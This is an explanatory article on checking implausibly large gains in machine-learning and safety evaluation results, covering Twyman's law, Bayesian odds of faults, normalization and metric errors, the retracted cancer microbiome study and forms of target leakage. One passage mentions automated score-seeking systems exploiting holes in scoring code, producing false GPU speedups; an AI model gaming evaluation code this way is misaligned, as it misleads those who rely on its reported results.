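# Sanity Checks for Implausibly Large Gains in Machine Learning and Safety Evaluation Results

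## Why a very large gain should be checked first

Machine learning systems learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Their builders test them on cases that were not among those examples and compute a score. They report progress as a gain, which is the difference between that score and the score of an older or simpler method. Safety evaluations, which test whether an AI system does harm or helps people do it, produce the same kinds of scores and gains.

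Most gains are small, but occasionally a team reports one many times larger than its field is used to. The new system may really be that much better, the team may have been lucky with a small sample, or the measurement may contain a fault. A sanity check is a quick test for such faults. Whether one is worth running before accepting the result depends on how common faults are compared with real gains of that size.

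### From raw data to a reported score

In an invented example, a team wants to predict house sale prices from records of 10,000 past sales, each listing the house's floor area, age, neighbourhood and price. The evaluation pipeline is the chain of steps from these records to the number in the team's report.

The team first splits the records into three sets. The model learns from the training set, which contains 7,000 sales. The team uses another 1,500, the validation set, to choose settings such as the model's size or when to stop training. The last 1,500 are the test set. They stand in for houses that nobody has sold yet, so the team must not use them to build or choose the model.

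Next, the team preprocesses the data by normalizing the prices, because many models learn better from small numbers than from large ones. It subtracts the mean, say €400,000, and divides by the standard deviation (a measure of spread), say €150,000, so a house that sold for €550,000 becomes 1.0. Comparing normalized errors can mislead if the scales differ. Suppose the model's typical error is 0.2 on this scale, and a rival group that divided its prices by a standard deviation of €75,000 has published an error of 0.4. Both models typically miss by €30,000, and the apparent halving of the error is only a difference in units.

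Leakage occurs when information that would be unavailable in real use reaches the model or its builders and raises the score. For example, if a model that predicts house prices is given the tax each buyer paid on the purchase, it can work out the price from the tax. It will score very well on the test set but be useless for a house still on the market, because no tax has been paid yet. Michael Lones, a computer scientist at Heriot-Watt University, describes a subtler case in The Gradient's *Why Doesn't My Model Work?* (2024). In a series of papers on predicting premature birth, researchers had added synthetic records to their data before splitting it, so the training set contained altered copies of test cases. When reviewers corrected this, performance fell from nearly perfect to not much better than random.

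The team will train many versions of its model, perhaps 200, and keep one. If it chooses by test score, it is choosing partly for luck, because some version will happen to suit the 1,500 houses in the test set. This mistake is called test-set tuning, and Lones counts it among the most common forms of leakage. The team can avoid it by using validation scores to choose.

A metric turns a set of predictions into one number, such as the average distance between predicted and actual house prices. A bug in the code that computes this number can make a model look better than it is. Suppose the true average error over 1,500 houses is €30,000, counting a fair substitute guess that misses by €120,000 for each of the 150 houses where the model gave no usable number. If the script silently skips those 150 houses, the average error over the remaining 1,350 is €20,000, a third lower, even though the model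 is no better.

Last, the team compares its score with a baseline, the existing or simple method against which it measures the gain. The average price of recent sales in the same neighbourhood would be a fair baseline, but almost any model would look good beside the national average price. Researchers do sometimes choose baselines that are too weak. Lones gives the example of the autoformer, a complex neural network for forecasting, which performs worse than a rule that predicts no change at the next time step.

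The size of the false gain depends little on the model's quality. Even a mediocre model would have an error close to zero if its inputs included the tax column.

### Twyman's law

*The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) says that the best data scientists follow Twyman's law: "Any figure that looks interesting or different ..."

The name comes from Tony Twyman, who measured British radio and television audiences for more than fifty years and advised the country's television ratings body until 2010. Daily Research News Online's *Obituary* (2014) describes his career but doesn't mention the law. Twyman apparently never wrote the law down, according to *Twyman’s Law and Experimentation Trustworthiness* (2020), a chapter in a handbook on online experiments, and several wordings are in use.

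The law found its main use in A/B tests. An A/B test shows the current version of a site to a random half of its visitors and a changed version to the other half, then compares how many click or buy, or how much they spend. Large companies run tens of thousands of these tests a year, so they know unusually well what size of effect to expect. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) reports that only a third of the ideas tested on Microsoft's platform improved the metric they were meant to improve, and cites an estimate that about 10% of Google's experiments led to a change in the business. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that typical effects are under 1% and rarely exceed 2 or 3%. At Airbnb, 250 experiments on search results over a year and a half raised the share of visitors who booked by 6% in total, or about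 0.3% per successful experiment.

The limit on gains from real improvements does not apply to gains caused by faults. Kohavi (2012) describes a bug that made Bing, Microsoft's search engine, show users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue also rose, so the bug would have looked like an improvement to anyone watching only those two metrics. Both rose because people who do not find what they want search again and click on more advertisements.

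A very large gain can also come from luck. A marketing journal published an A/B test of 919 visits in which rounding the corners of web elements raised click-through by 55%. Kohavi and colleagues (2026) report three repetitions on other websites, with more than 7 million users in total. The gains were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of which they could distinguish from zero. They found no bug and attribute the 55% result to the winner's curse, meaning that a very small experiment reaches statistical significance only when luck has greatly exaggerated the effect.

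The same paper describes a test of almost the same change that did contain a fault. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, rounded the corners of its donation box and measured an effect of −15%. Staff thought that was implausibly large and called in an outside statistician, who noticed that the two groups were out of balance. Because of a bug, the share of data in the changed group had drifted between 50% and 100% instead of staying at 50%. More visitors would have corrected the 55% result but not Wikimedia's, because a bug in how visitors are assigned or recorded distorts a large sample as much as a small one.

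The word "usually" in the law allows for exceptions. In 2012 a Bing engineer tried an idea that had sat on a list for more than six months, a change to how advertisement headlines appeared. Within hours, revenue was so high that it set off an automatic "too good to be true" alert. Such alerts usually signal a bug, according to Kohavi and Thomke, but this gain was real. The change raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. *Introduction and Motivation*, the first chapter of the same handbook, reports that a simple change produces so big an improvement once every few years. Bing runs over 10,000 experiments a year, so that is one experiment in some tens of thousands.

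### The odds that a large gain is a fault

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns all this into a number. Write F for an experiment that contains a score-inflating fault, S for a sound one, and L for a reported gain of 10 percentage points or more. Then

$$P(F \mid L) = \frac{P(L \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(L \mid F)\,P(F) + P(L \mid S)\,P(S)}$$

The bar means "given": the left-hand side is the probability of a fault, given that the gain is large.

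This example uses invented figures. Suppose 5% of 100,000 experiments contain a fault that inflates the score, and a fifth of those show a gain of 10 points or more. That makes 1,000 large gains from faults. Suppose also that one in a thousand of the 95,000 experiments without a fault truly gains that much, which makes 95 real large gains. About 91% of the large gains (1,000 out of 1,095) would then come from faults.

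Before anyone saw the result, the chance of a fault was 5%. Seeing the large gain raised it to 91%, because a gain that large is 200 times as common among faulty experiments as among sound ones (20% against 0.1%). If a one-point gain occurs in a tenth of both sound and faulty experiments, seeing one leaves the chance of a fault at 5%. So it makes sense to inspect the largest gains most closely, even though a small gain can also be false.

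If true large gains occur in 2% of sound experiments instead of 0.1%, the batch contains 1,900 real large gains and the same 1,000 false ones. The chance that a large gain comes from a fault then drops to about 34%. A fault and a real gain are equally likely when the rate of true large gains is a little over 1%. The table also varies the share of faulty experiments, but still assumes that a fifth of faulty experiments show a large gain.

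| Share of experiments with a score-inflating fault | Chance that a large gain is a fault, if 0.1% of sound experiments truly gain that much | The same, if 2% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 9% |
| 5% | 91% | 34% |
| 20% | 98% | 71% |

There is only partial evidence on which row is realistic. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 44 ways to inflate a result but doesn't estimate how common any of them is. For leakage, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan keep a list of reviews that found it in published research, in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. By May 2024 the list covered 30 fields and 648 affected papers. The affected share ran from 18 of 122 papers in a review of brain imaging to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging, and a review of legal prediction found leakage in 156 of 171.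 The list includes only reviews that found leakage, so these shares overstate the average, and a leak need not produce a gain of 10 points. Even so, 5% looks low for applied research of this sort.

Website experimenters do a similar calculation for luck instead of faults, using measured base rates. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) gives the example of Airbnb's search team, where about 8% of ideas work. Out of 1,000 experiments, 80 ideas are good, and a test with the usual 80% power detects 64 of them. The other 920 do nothing, but at the usual threshold 2.5% of them, or 23, look like wins by chance. So 23 of the 87 apparent wins are false, about 26%. At Microsoft, where a third of ideas work, the same power and threshold make only 5.9% of apparent wins false.

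Kohavi and his two co-authors apply the method to a published case study that reported a 337% rise in the share of visitors who took the action the site wanted. The result rested on 3 such visitors out of 82 with the old page and 12 out of 75 with the new one. A test that small had about a 3% chance of detecting a 10% improvement, which would already be large. Even with Microsoft's generous success rate, the chance that the result was false is 63%. One reader objected, in a comment on the paper's online copy, that the 3% figure assumes a modest effect, and that a team that truly expected a 337% rise would have needed only about 36 visitors per version. That arithmetic is right, but Kohavi replied that the expected effect must be fixed before the experiment, and that in practice anything above 5% is rare. The dispute is therefore entirely about the prior, the probability one assigns before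 seeing the data, and the three authors have strong evidence for theirs. Across tens of thousands of tests at four companies, they had never seen an improvement anywhere near that size.

A prior against large gains can be too strong, though. *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* (Kohavi, 2014) models the change in sessions per user at Bing as a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.25%. A gain of 2% would then lie eight standard deviations out, with a probability of about one in 10<sup>15</sup>. Thousands of past experiments justify calling such a gain very surprising, but they don't justify that particular number, which depends on the assumed shape of the curve far beyond any data. Anyone who took it literally would keep rejecting a real breakthrough despite nearly any amount of evidence.

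### When real jumps become common

How suspicious a reviewer should be therefore depends on how often real jumps occur in a given field at a given time. For button shapes they almost never occur, and that has probably not changed in a decade. In AI they have become more common, as the real jumps of 2026 on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath show. A reviewer who still works from the habits of a slower period, when a gain of a point or two made a good year, is using the left-hand column of the table when the right-hand column now applies, and will dismiss true results.

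Checking is still worthwhile further to the right, where real progress is faster. A 34% chance of a fault is about seven times the chance for an experiment picked at random. The fault rate may also rise as real progress speeds up, because an automated system that searches for a higher score can find a hole in the scoring code as easily as a better method. Some reported speedups of GPU programs turned out to be false for this reason. If the share of faulty experiments rose to 20% over the same period, the chance that a large gain hides a fault would be 71%, fairly close to where it started. Passing a check lowers that chance by an amount that depends on how reliably the check catches faults.

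The prior also has to match the kind of claim. Many new frontier models have recently made large, real gains on hard benchmarks, but few small adjustments to a standard method have doubled its accuracy on a dataset people have worked on for years.

### Why welcome results get less scrutiny

Faults that inflate a score are more likely to survive than faults that lower it, which the calculations so far ignore. Developers look for a bug when a score is disappointingly low, but tend to write up the result when it is high. Lones describes the usual process, in which they train a model, test it, and keep adjusting and retesting it until the score is good enough. They therefore stop looking for faults once they are satisfied with the score, even though a fault may have inflated it.

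A second hypothetical example shows how much this can distort results. A team makes 100 mistakes, 50 that lower the score and 50 that raise it. It searches for the ones that lower the score and fixes 40 of them, but finds and fixes only 10 of the others by chance. Of the 50 mistakes that remain, 40 inflate the result, even though the original mistakes were evenly split.

Incentives also tend to inflate reported gains. Leech and colleagues observe that machine learning researchers evaluate the methods they design, and that publication generally requires a method to outperform its competitors. The inflation doesn't require dishonesty, and they mark many of the practices in their catalogue as plausibly accidental. Narayanan reports several such failures in his own applied work and expects more.

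Outsiders cannot easily make up for a missing check. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined four papers on predicting civil war, published in leading political science journals. All four reported that complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Leakage had affected all four, and once the errors were corrected, the complex models did not perform substantively better in any of them. Readers could not have discovered the errors from the papers alone.

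Some fields routinely treat surprising claims with suspicion. Kohavi's 2014 slides give the example of a claimed proof that P = NP, a famous conjecture in computer science that most experts believe is false. An editor who receives such a proof sends it straight to a reviewer to find the bug. Bing's alert automatically prompted a similar check. The size of the gain triggered it, even though the result looked like good news, and the team looked for a bug before accepting the gain.

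## Errors of scale: mismatched normalization and metrics computed on scaled data

When a forecasting result sets off an alert like Bing's, the quickest check is whether the errors are in the same units. Errors on normalized data and errors on raw data look alike in a results table, and mixing them can produce a gain of almost any size for a model that is no better than the one it is compared with.

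### What rescaling does to an error

Suppose a model forecasts an office building's daily electricity use. Its builders normalize each day's use *y* to *z* = (*y* − *m*)/*s*, where *m* is the mean and *s* the standard deviation. The model produces a forecast *ẑ* on this scale, and the builders turn it back into kilowatt-hours with *ŷ* = *m* + *sẑ*. Subtracting the forecast from the true value cancels the mean:

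$$y - \hat{y} = s\,(z - \hat{z})$$

Each miss in kilowatt-hours is therefore *s* times the miss on the normalized scale. Normalization divides the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the misses, by *s*. It divides the mean squared error (MSE), which averages the squares of the misses, by *s*²:

$$\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{normalized}} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{raw}}}{s^2}$$

In this invented example *s* is 40 kWh, so *s*² is 1,600.

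| | MSE in raw units (kWh²) | MSE on normalized data |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 400 | 0.25 |
| Baseline | 380 | 0.2375 |

If the builders report 0.25 for their own model and copy 380 from the paper that introduced the baseline, the comparison will appear to show a 99.9% reduction in error. When both errors are measured on the same scale, the new model is about 5% worse.

The false gain comes entirely from *s*², so it depends on the choice of unit. In watt-hours, *s*² would be 1.6 billion. In megawatt-hours, it would be 0.0016, and the baseline's raw error would be 0.00038. The same mix-up would then make the new model look more than 600 times worse, and the builders would probably notice it the same day.

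Dividing each raw MSE by the variance of the test targets shows the mismatch. The ratio is unitless, and it is 1 for a forecaster that predicts the mean every day and 0 for a perfect one. Statisticians usually report one minus this ratio, called R². Here the ratio is 0.25 for the new model and 0.2375 for the baseline. If the reported 0.25 really were in kWh², the ratio would be 0.00016. The model would then typically miss by 0.5 kWh in a building whose daily use has a standard deviation of 40 kWh, and few buildings are that predictable.

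### Normalization faults inside the pipeline

A mismatched table mixes up two correct numbers, but a fault earlier in the pipeline makes the number itself too high or too low, depending on the fault.

A scoring script may convert only the forecasts or only the targets back to the original units. If the building uses 200 kWh on an average day and the script compares normalized forecasts, which lie mostly between −2 and 2, with raw targets, each error is close to the building's whole daily use, and the MSE is about 41,500 instead of 400. The team will notice a score this bad unless the bug affects only the baseline. Shifting and rescaling the forecasts doesn't change their correlation with the targets, so a team that reports only correlation may never find the bug.

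Normalizing the test set with its own mean and standard deviation, instead of the training set's, can raise or lower the reported error. If the test year is volatile, with a standard deviation of 60 kWh, the new model's normalized error falls from 0.25 to 0.11 although its forecasts are the same. This looks like an improvement of more than half over a baseline scaled with the training set's statistics. In a calm year with a standard deviation of 20 kWh, the error would rise to 1. If every method is scaled with the same statistics, the ratio between their errors stays the same, so the comparison is unaffected.

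Using the test set's mean to convert forecasts back to kWh also leaks information about the test period. If average use has risen to 260 kWh since training, the forecasts will centre on 260, which nobody could have known at the start of the year, and this inflates the score. The effect is small when training and test cases are random draws from one population, and in the cases researchers have measured, fitting a single scaler to all the data has barely changed the results.

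Forecasters often normalize each window of a series separately because the series' level drifts over time. A window consists of a history, which the model receives, and a horizon, which it has to predict. The mean and standard deviation should be computed from the history alone. If the code computes them over the whole window, the inputs leak information about the horizon. The normalized window must average zero, so when the history and horizon are the same length, the horizon's average is the history's average with the sign reversed. For example, if the history averages 180 kWh and the horizon 220, the window's mean is 200. Before division by the standard deviation, the inputs average −20, and a model can learn that the horizon will average +20. This inflates the score, most of all on series whose level jumps, where forecasting without the leak is hardest.

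A model may legitimately try to predict the horizon's level. *Dish-TS* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an add-on that estimates the horizon's level and spread from the history. The add-on learns from true horizon means during training, which is fair because the training targets are known anyway, and it receives only the history at test time. The paper reports average improvements of 28.6% when forecasting single series and 21.9% when forecasting many series at once.

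Those averages partly reflect how the Dish-TS paper scaled its baselines. It trained every model on raw data, whereas the papers that introduced two of its three baselines, Informer and Autoformer, had normalized the data first. Neither converged well on raw electricity data. On the longest electricity forecasts, adding Dish-TS cut Autoformer's MSE by 82%. The cut was only 21% relative to Autoformer with RevIN, an older method that normalizes each window by its history, so RevIN alone would have delivered most of the 82%.

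Scaling inputs differently in training and testing usually lowers the score. If a model was trained on normalized temperatures, where 1.5 means a hot day, a raw reading of 25 is far outside its training data. A model that renormalizes each input internally is unaffected, as long as the two scalings differ only by a shift and a stretch.

A fault that worsens a model's score can still create an apparent gain if it affects the baseline. *Exploring Progress in Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares published results for Graph WaveNet, a traffic-forecasting network often used as a baseline. On one dataset, papers had reported mean absolute errors as high as 28.15. Shao and colleagues reran the model and got 18.80, a third lower. They attribute such gaps to differences in normalization, training settings and metric code, but did not measure how much each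 contributed. A new model with an error of 22 would look 22% better than the worst published figure but would be clearly worse than the rerun baseline.

### Reporting errors on normalized data

Many papers on long-range forecasting report errors only on the normalized scale. This creates no false gain if they use the same scaling for every method. They have good reason to normalize, because a dataset may contain hundreds of series of different magnitudes, and the largest would dominate an average of raw errors.

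In *Learning the Context of Errors*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared pretrained forecasting models that normalize data internally in different ways, so the errors on those internal scales were not comparable. They therefore computed every error in raw units and divided it by one constant per dataset. Dividing both methods' errors by the same constant does not change their ratio, so a 10% reduction in raw error is still a 10% reduction after scaling.

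Shao and colleagues argue that normalized errors look deceptively small. On a dataset of electricity transformer readings, PatchTST was the best of the four models they compared, with a normalized mean absolute error of 0.43. Few readers would guess from that figure that, in the original units, its absolute errors add up to 34% of the total of the true values.

The choice of scale can also change which model ranks higher. On the same dataset, another model, Crossformer, has a lower normalized mean absolute error than two older models (0.456 against 0.460 and 0.483) but a higher error in the original units (1.83 against 1.71 and 1.74). This can happen because each series has its own standard deviation. For example, if two series have standard deviations of 1 and 10, model A might have normalized errors of 0.2 and 0.5 on them, and model B 0.5 and 0.3. A then has the lower normalized average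 (0.35 against 0.40). In the original units, A's errors are 0.2 and 5 and B's are 0.5 and 3, so B has the lower average (1.75 against 2.6). Both rankings are correct, but the normalized average counts every series equally, while the average in original units gives more weight to series that vary more.

Normalized errors are also hard to compare between papers. On a second transformer dataset, Shao and colleagues report an MSE of 0.390 for PatchTST, while Dai and colleagues report 0.053 when it forecasts 336 steps ahead. Other differences between the papers, such as the length of the history, are unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap, so most of it probably comes from the scaling. Anyone who compared a new result on the second scale with a baseline on the first would see an apparent 86% reduction in error before any real improvement. Normalized errors are enough to rank methods within one table,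 but readers also need the raw errors or the scaling constant to judge whether the forecasts are good or to compare them with another paper's.

### The wrong denominator

A mismatch by a factor of *s*² is usually easy to spot once somebody looks. Islam and Mohammed (2026) describe a much smaller mismatch in their own work that reversed a finding. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, published in August 2026, compares 24 ways to forecast the monthly spending of 1,887 customers of their employer, Field Nation, an online marketplace where businesses hire technicians for on-site jobs. For each customer, the company's system averages the forecasts of the three methods that have done best so far. Islam and Mohammed wanted to know whether this rule beats always using the company's standard forecast, which is the figure for the same month last year, adjusted for recent momentum.

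Customers differ greatly in size, so they divided each method's root mean squared error (RMSE, the square root of the MSE) by the RMSE of a simple reference forecast. For the rule's averaged forecast, however, they divided by the reference forecast's mean absolute error. That number is smaller, because squaring gives large misses extra weight. The two are equal only when all the misses are the same size. If the misses follow a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation σ, the mean absolute error is σ√(2/π), and

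$$\frac{\mathrm{RMSE}}{\mathrm{MAE}} = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}} \approx 1.25$$

The smaller denominator inflated only the rule's error. In the first run, the rule scored substantially worse than doing nothing, and the difference appeared overwhelmingly statistically significant. With the right denominator, the rule's error was 23.5% lower than the standard forecast's (0.724 against 0.946).

A factor of 1.25 would not have reversed that result, since 0.724 × 1.25 is about 0.91. But these customers' spending is spiky, and occasional large misses push the factor up. If the reference forecast misses by 1 in five months and by 10 in the sixth, its RMSE is 4.18 and its mean absolute error is 2.5, so the factor is 1.67. The rule would then score 1.21 and look 28% worse than the standard forecast.

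If the mistake had affected the standard forecast instead, even a factor of 1.25 would have turned the real gain of 23.5% into one of 39%, which might well have gone into the paper. Islam and Mohammed note that a plausibility check doesn't catch this kind of mistake, because the wrong answer was not obviously absurd. They now report two metrics, one based on squared errors and one on absolute errors, so that a disagreement between them serves as a warning.

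The same inequality can also reveal mistakes in published tables. Fan and colleagues multiplied errors by powers of ten to keep the numbers readable, and they list the multipliers in an appendix. For the transformer data, the listed multiplier is 0.1 for both the MSE and the mean absolute error. Reversing this scaling for one pair of entries gives an MSE of 3.39 and a mean absolute error of 13.43. The mean absolute error cannot exceed the square root of the MSE, which is 1.84, so one of the multipliers must be wrong. Comparisons within a column remain valid because all its entries for a dataset share a multiplier, but readers cannot safely convert those columns back to the original units.

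### The cancer microbiome classifiers

Normalization can also leak the labels into the data. In March 2020, a study in *Nature* from Rob Knight's group at the University of California San Diego reported that different cancers carry distinctive mixtures of microbes. The group had analysed 17,625 samples from the Cancer Genome Atlas, a collection of genetic sequences from tumours, healthy tissue and blood that covers 33 types of cancer. Most of its classifiers were 95 to 100% accurate using only the microbial data. According to Retraction Watch, other papers cited the study 610 times, and it was key to forming a start-up, Micronoma.

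A sequencing machine produces short fragments of sequence called reads. The group took the reads that had not matched the human genome, compared them with a database of microbial genomes, and counted how many belonged to each of 1,993 genera. Such counts vary between hospitals and sequencing centres. To remove these differences, known as batch effects, the group used supervised normalization, in which the software also receives a label for each sample and should preserve differences between the labelled groups.

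This is safe only if the label is unrelated to the batches. *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses* (gtonkinhill, 2023) showed this with a simulation of 200 samples in four batches and no real disease. When gtonkinhill assigned two fake diseases at random, the normalization removed the batch effects and added no obvious signal. When one fake disease was much more common in some batches than in others, the normalized samples clustered by disease. If disease and batch are correlated, preserving differences between diseases also preserves some of the differences between batches.

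Knight's group gave the software a label for the kind of sample (tumour, healthy tissue or blood), not the cancer type. Gregory Sepich-Poore, the *Nature* study's first author, pointed this out, and gtonkinhill corrected the post. The kind of sample still correlates with the hospital it came from, which may have exaggerated differences between tumours and healthy tissue. Exactly how the cancer type got into the normalized values remains unclear.

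Information about cancer type almost certainly did get into the normalized data. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) compared the raw counts with the normalized ones in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*. All but one of the 17,625 samples had zero reads from Hepandensovirus, a shrimp virus, and the exception had two. After normalization, 71 of the 79 samples of adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, had the identical value 3.078874655. Only 77 other samples had a value that low or lower, so a cut-off there would find 90% of these cancers and wrongly flag about 0.4% of all samples. The virus was the most heavily weighted feature in one of the classifiers for that cancer.

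Gihawi and colleagues then tested the whole method on 12,803 tumours and 66 genera for which every raw count was zero, so the raw data could not distinguish one cancer from another. They ran the original group's code on the corresponding normalized values. The classifiers correctly identified a median of 94% of tumours of the target type and correctly rejected a median of 90% of the others. For 14 of 32 cancer types, they matched or beat the published AUC (the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one). Holding back a test set would not have exposed the fault, because normalization had tagged the test samples by cancer type in the same way as the training samples.

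The raw counts were badly wrong too. The first filter had missed millions of human reads. The microbial database lacked the human genome but included draft bacterial genomes contaminated with human DNA, so the software counted human reads as bacteria. In bladder cancer samples, the original study reported an average of 560,000 reads from *Streptococcus*, and the reanalysis found 36. This error undermines the biological claim, but it probably isn't what made the classifiers so accurate. gtonkinhill argued that stray human reads are unlikely to differ enough between cancers to tell them all apart.

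Knight disputed both criticisms in MDedge's *The Long, Controversial Search for a ‘Cancer Microbiome’*. He said that less than 1% of the microbial genomes overlapped with human ones, that removing them did not change the findings, and that his team could still distinguish cancers without the disputed technique. Steven Salzberg, senior author on the reanalysis, replied that Knight was describing a different database from the one in the study. The original group's full defence, *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, February 2024), maintained that the signatures exist and persist when the methods change.

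The group based part of its defence on three cancers sequenced at the same centre, where it used the critics' own cleaned counts without any normalization and still found a difference. But the samples came from different hospitals and different parts of the body. When gtonkinhill adjusted for both in the two cancers that had healthy tissue for comparison, no obvious difference remained. On a larger set of 1,809 tumours of 16 types, a classifier trained after similar adjustments had an accuracy of 6%, compared with 11% for always guessing the most common type. gtonkinhill acknowledged that adjustments this strict can also remove a real signal, because some hospitals contributed mainly certain cancers.

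*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. According to the notice, expert reviewers had confirmed that some findings were affected and that the corresponding conclusions no longer had support. Gihawi and colleagues list more than a dozen studies that had already used the data and consider their results likely to be invalid as well. In one, Hermida and colleagues built models of patient survival from the normalized values. Another predicted breast cancer survival partly from *Methanothermus*, a microbe that lives in deep-sea hydrothermal vents.

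Whether a weaker signal exists is still unresolved, according to a September 2026 review, *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*, which notes that the original authors have not conceded the broader claim. Their best recent support comes from *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* (2026), which compares microbial profiles from two separate analyses of the Atlas. For about 20 of 24 cancers, a cancer's profile in one analysis was closer to the same cancer's profile in the other than to those of different cancers. The paper concludes that the signatures are biological and not artefacts of processing. This agreement is evidence against a fault in either group's software, but it cannot rule out contamination or hospital differences already in the samples, because both analyses start from the same sequences.

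## Target leakage: when the answer reaches the model

The cancer microbiome classifiers scored well because normalization had added a signal to each sample that identified its cancer type. That was an unusual case of target leakage, in which a model's inputs or training examples contain the answer it is supposed to predict. More often, someone leaves in a column that could only have been filled in after the outcome, or puts the same patient in both the training and test sets. The size of the false gain depends on how many test cases the leak affects and how clearly it reveals the answer.

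### Eight types of leakage

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) sorts leakage into eight types. The first four in the table arise when researchers don't keep the test set separate from the training set. The fifth concerns inputs the model should not have. In the last three, the test set does not represent the cases the researchers make claims about. The right-hand column shows how many of the 41 reviews on Princeton University's running list mention each type, and some reviews mention several.

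| Type | Example | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No test set | Scoring a model on the data it learned from | 14 |
| Preprocessing training and test data together | Creating synthetic cases before the split | 10 |
| Choosing input columns on training and test data together | Picking the genes that best match all the labels | 9 |
| Duplicates | The same record in both sets | 4 |
| Illegitimate inputs | Blood-pressure drugs as an input for predicting high blood pressure | 7 |
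| Temporal leakage | Training on records from after the test period | 4 |
| Dependent cases | Tissue images from one patient in both sets | 11 |
| Sampling bias | Leaving borderline cases of autism out of the test set | 6 |

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 paper drew on 22 reviews, which found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. By May 2024 their list had grown to the 648 papers in 30 fields mentioned earlier. The increase shows that more people have looked for leakage, but it is weak evidence that leakage is becoming more common. Both totals are probably too low for the fields they cover, because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

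Scientists are more likely to make these mistakes than entrants in a prediction contest. Contest organizers withhold the test answers until the end, but a scientist usually has the whole dataset, including the answers, while building the model.

Not all eight types are target leakage. Leaving borderline cases of autism out of the test set, a form of sampling bias, makes the test easier but doesn't give the model any answers. Kapoor and Narayanan include sampling bias because it also inflates scores, although earlier classifications did not count it as leakage.

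### Inputs that come from the outcome

The blood-pressure example comes from a published study that used patients' prescriptions to predict hypertension. Doctors prescribe blood-pressure drugs after diagnosing the condition, so the model would not have this information about a new patient. If it did, there would be little left to predict. One of the four civil-war papers contains a similar mistake, using stand-ins for the outcome as inputs.

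Whether an input is legitimate depends on the question and on when the prediction is made. The same prescriptions would be a fair input for predicting strokes next year. A very strong correlation with the outcome is a reason to investigate a column, but it cannot show whether the column is a leak or just an excellent predictor. To tell which, someone has to find out when and why each value was recorded.

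A team can also create such an input by accident. Many models need numbers, so data scientists often use target encoding, which replaces a category, such as a customer's postcode, with the average outcome in that category, such as the share of customers there who cancelled. If the average includes the test cases, each test case's own answer becomes part of its input. In a postcode with *c* customers, that answer has a weight of 1/*c*, so if there is only one customer, the encoded value is the answer itself.

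Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured this effect on eight datasets by adding a column of random categories unrelated to the outcome, so any improvement had to come from the leak. The AUC of logistic regression rose by 0.059 with about two cases per category, 0.029 with five, 0.012 with ten and 0.006 with fifty. This roughly matches the 1/*c* weight, although the decline levels off a little towards the end.

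### The same case on both sides of the split

Suppose a model classifies a share *a* of new cases correctly, but a share *d* of the test cases also appear in its training set with their answers. If the model has memorized its training set, it gets all of these right, and its accuracy on the rest is still *a*. Its test accuracy is then

$$d + (1 - d)\,a = a + d\,(1 - a)$$

The false gain is *d*(1 − *a*), where *d* is the fraction of test cases that are duplicates and *a* is the model's accuracy on the rest. The gain is 2 percentage points if a tenth of the cases are duplicates and the model is 80% accurate on the rest, but 40 points if four-fifths are duplicates and it is 50% accurate.

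Models differ in how well they memorize. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, copied test rows into the training data of six kinds of model. Decision trees benefited most, because an unrestricted tree keeps splitting the data until it fits every training case. Nearest-neighbour models came second, because they label a case by looking up the most similar training cases, and a duplicated test case is most similar to its own copy. Logistic regression and naive Bayes benefited least, because they summarize the training set in a small set of numbers that a few extra rows barely change. AUC rose by 0.011 more for decision trees than for logistic regression when 5% of rows were duplicates, and by 0.064 more when 30% were.

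Sharma found the same pattern after copying a fifth of the test cases into the training set. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, gained 0.026 and logistic regression 0.007.

The two copies need not be identical. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted gene mutations from tissue images, with different images of the same patient in the training and test sets. A model can learn to recognize a patient's tissue and recall that patient's mutation, which doesn't help with new patients. Keeping all of a patient's images in the same set fixes this. Proteins from the same family cause a similar problem when a model predicts protein function. When nobody knows which cases are related, no split is certain to prevent leakage.

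If a hospital will use the model to monitor the same patients it was trained on, the right test uses new images of those patients, so it is fine for the training and test sets to share patients.

A language model can receive the answer without being trained on it. This can happen in agents, which are language models that work through a task in several steps, with software called a scaffold controlling what text the model sees. Suppose a scaffold for programming contests searches a collection of solved problems and adds the most similar one to the model's instructions. This is legitimate in itself, because human contestants study old problems too. But if the collection includes the test problems, the closest match to a test problem is the problem itself, and its solution is added to the instructions. If the model solves 40% of the problems unaided, and the scaffold finds the matching solution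 for half of all the problems, the formula gives a score of 70% (all of that half and 40% of the other), provided the model copies correctly. The scaffold's builders have to exclude the current problem from the search, along with any reworded copies of it.

### Columns chosen with all the labels

Genetic studies often measure thousands of genes in a small number of patients, so a natural first step is to discard the genes that seem unrelated to the disease. This leaks the target if the selection uses data from all the patients, including those later used to test the model.

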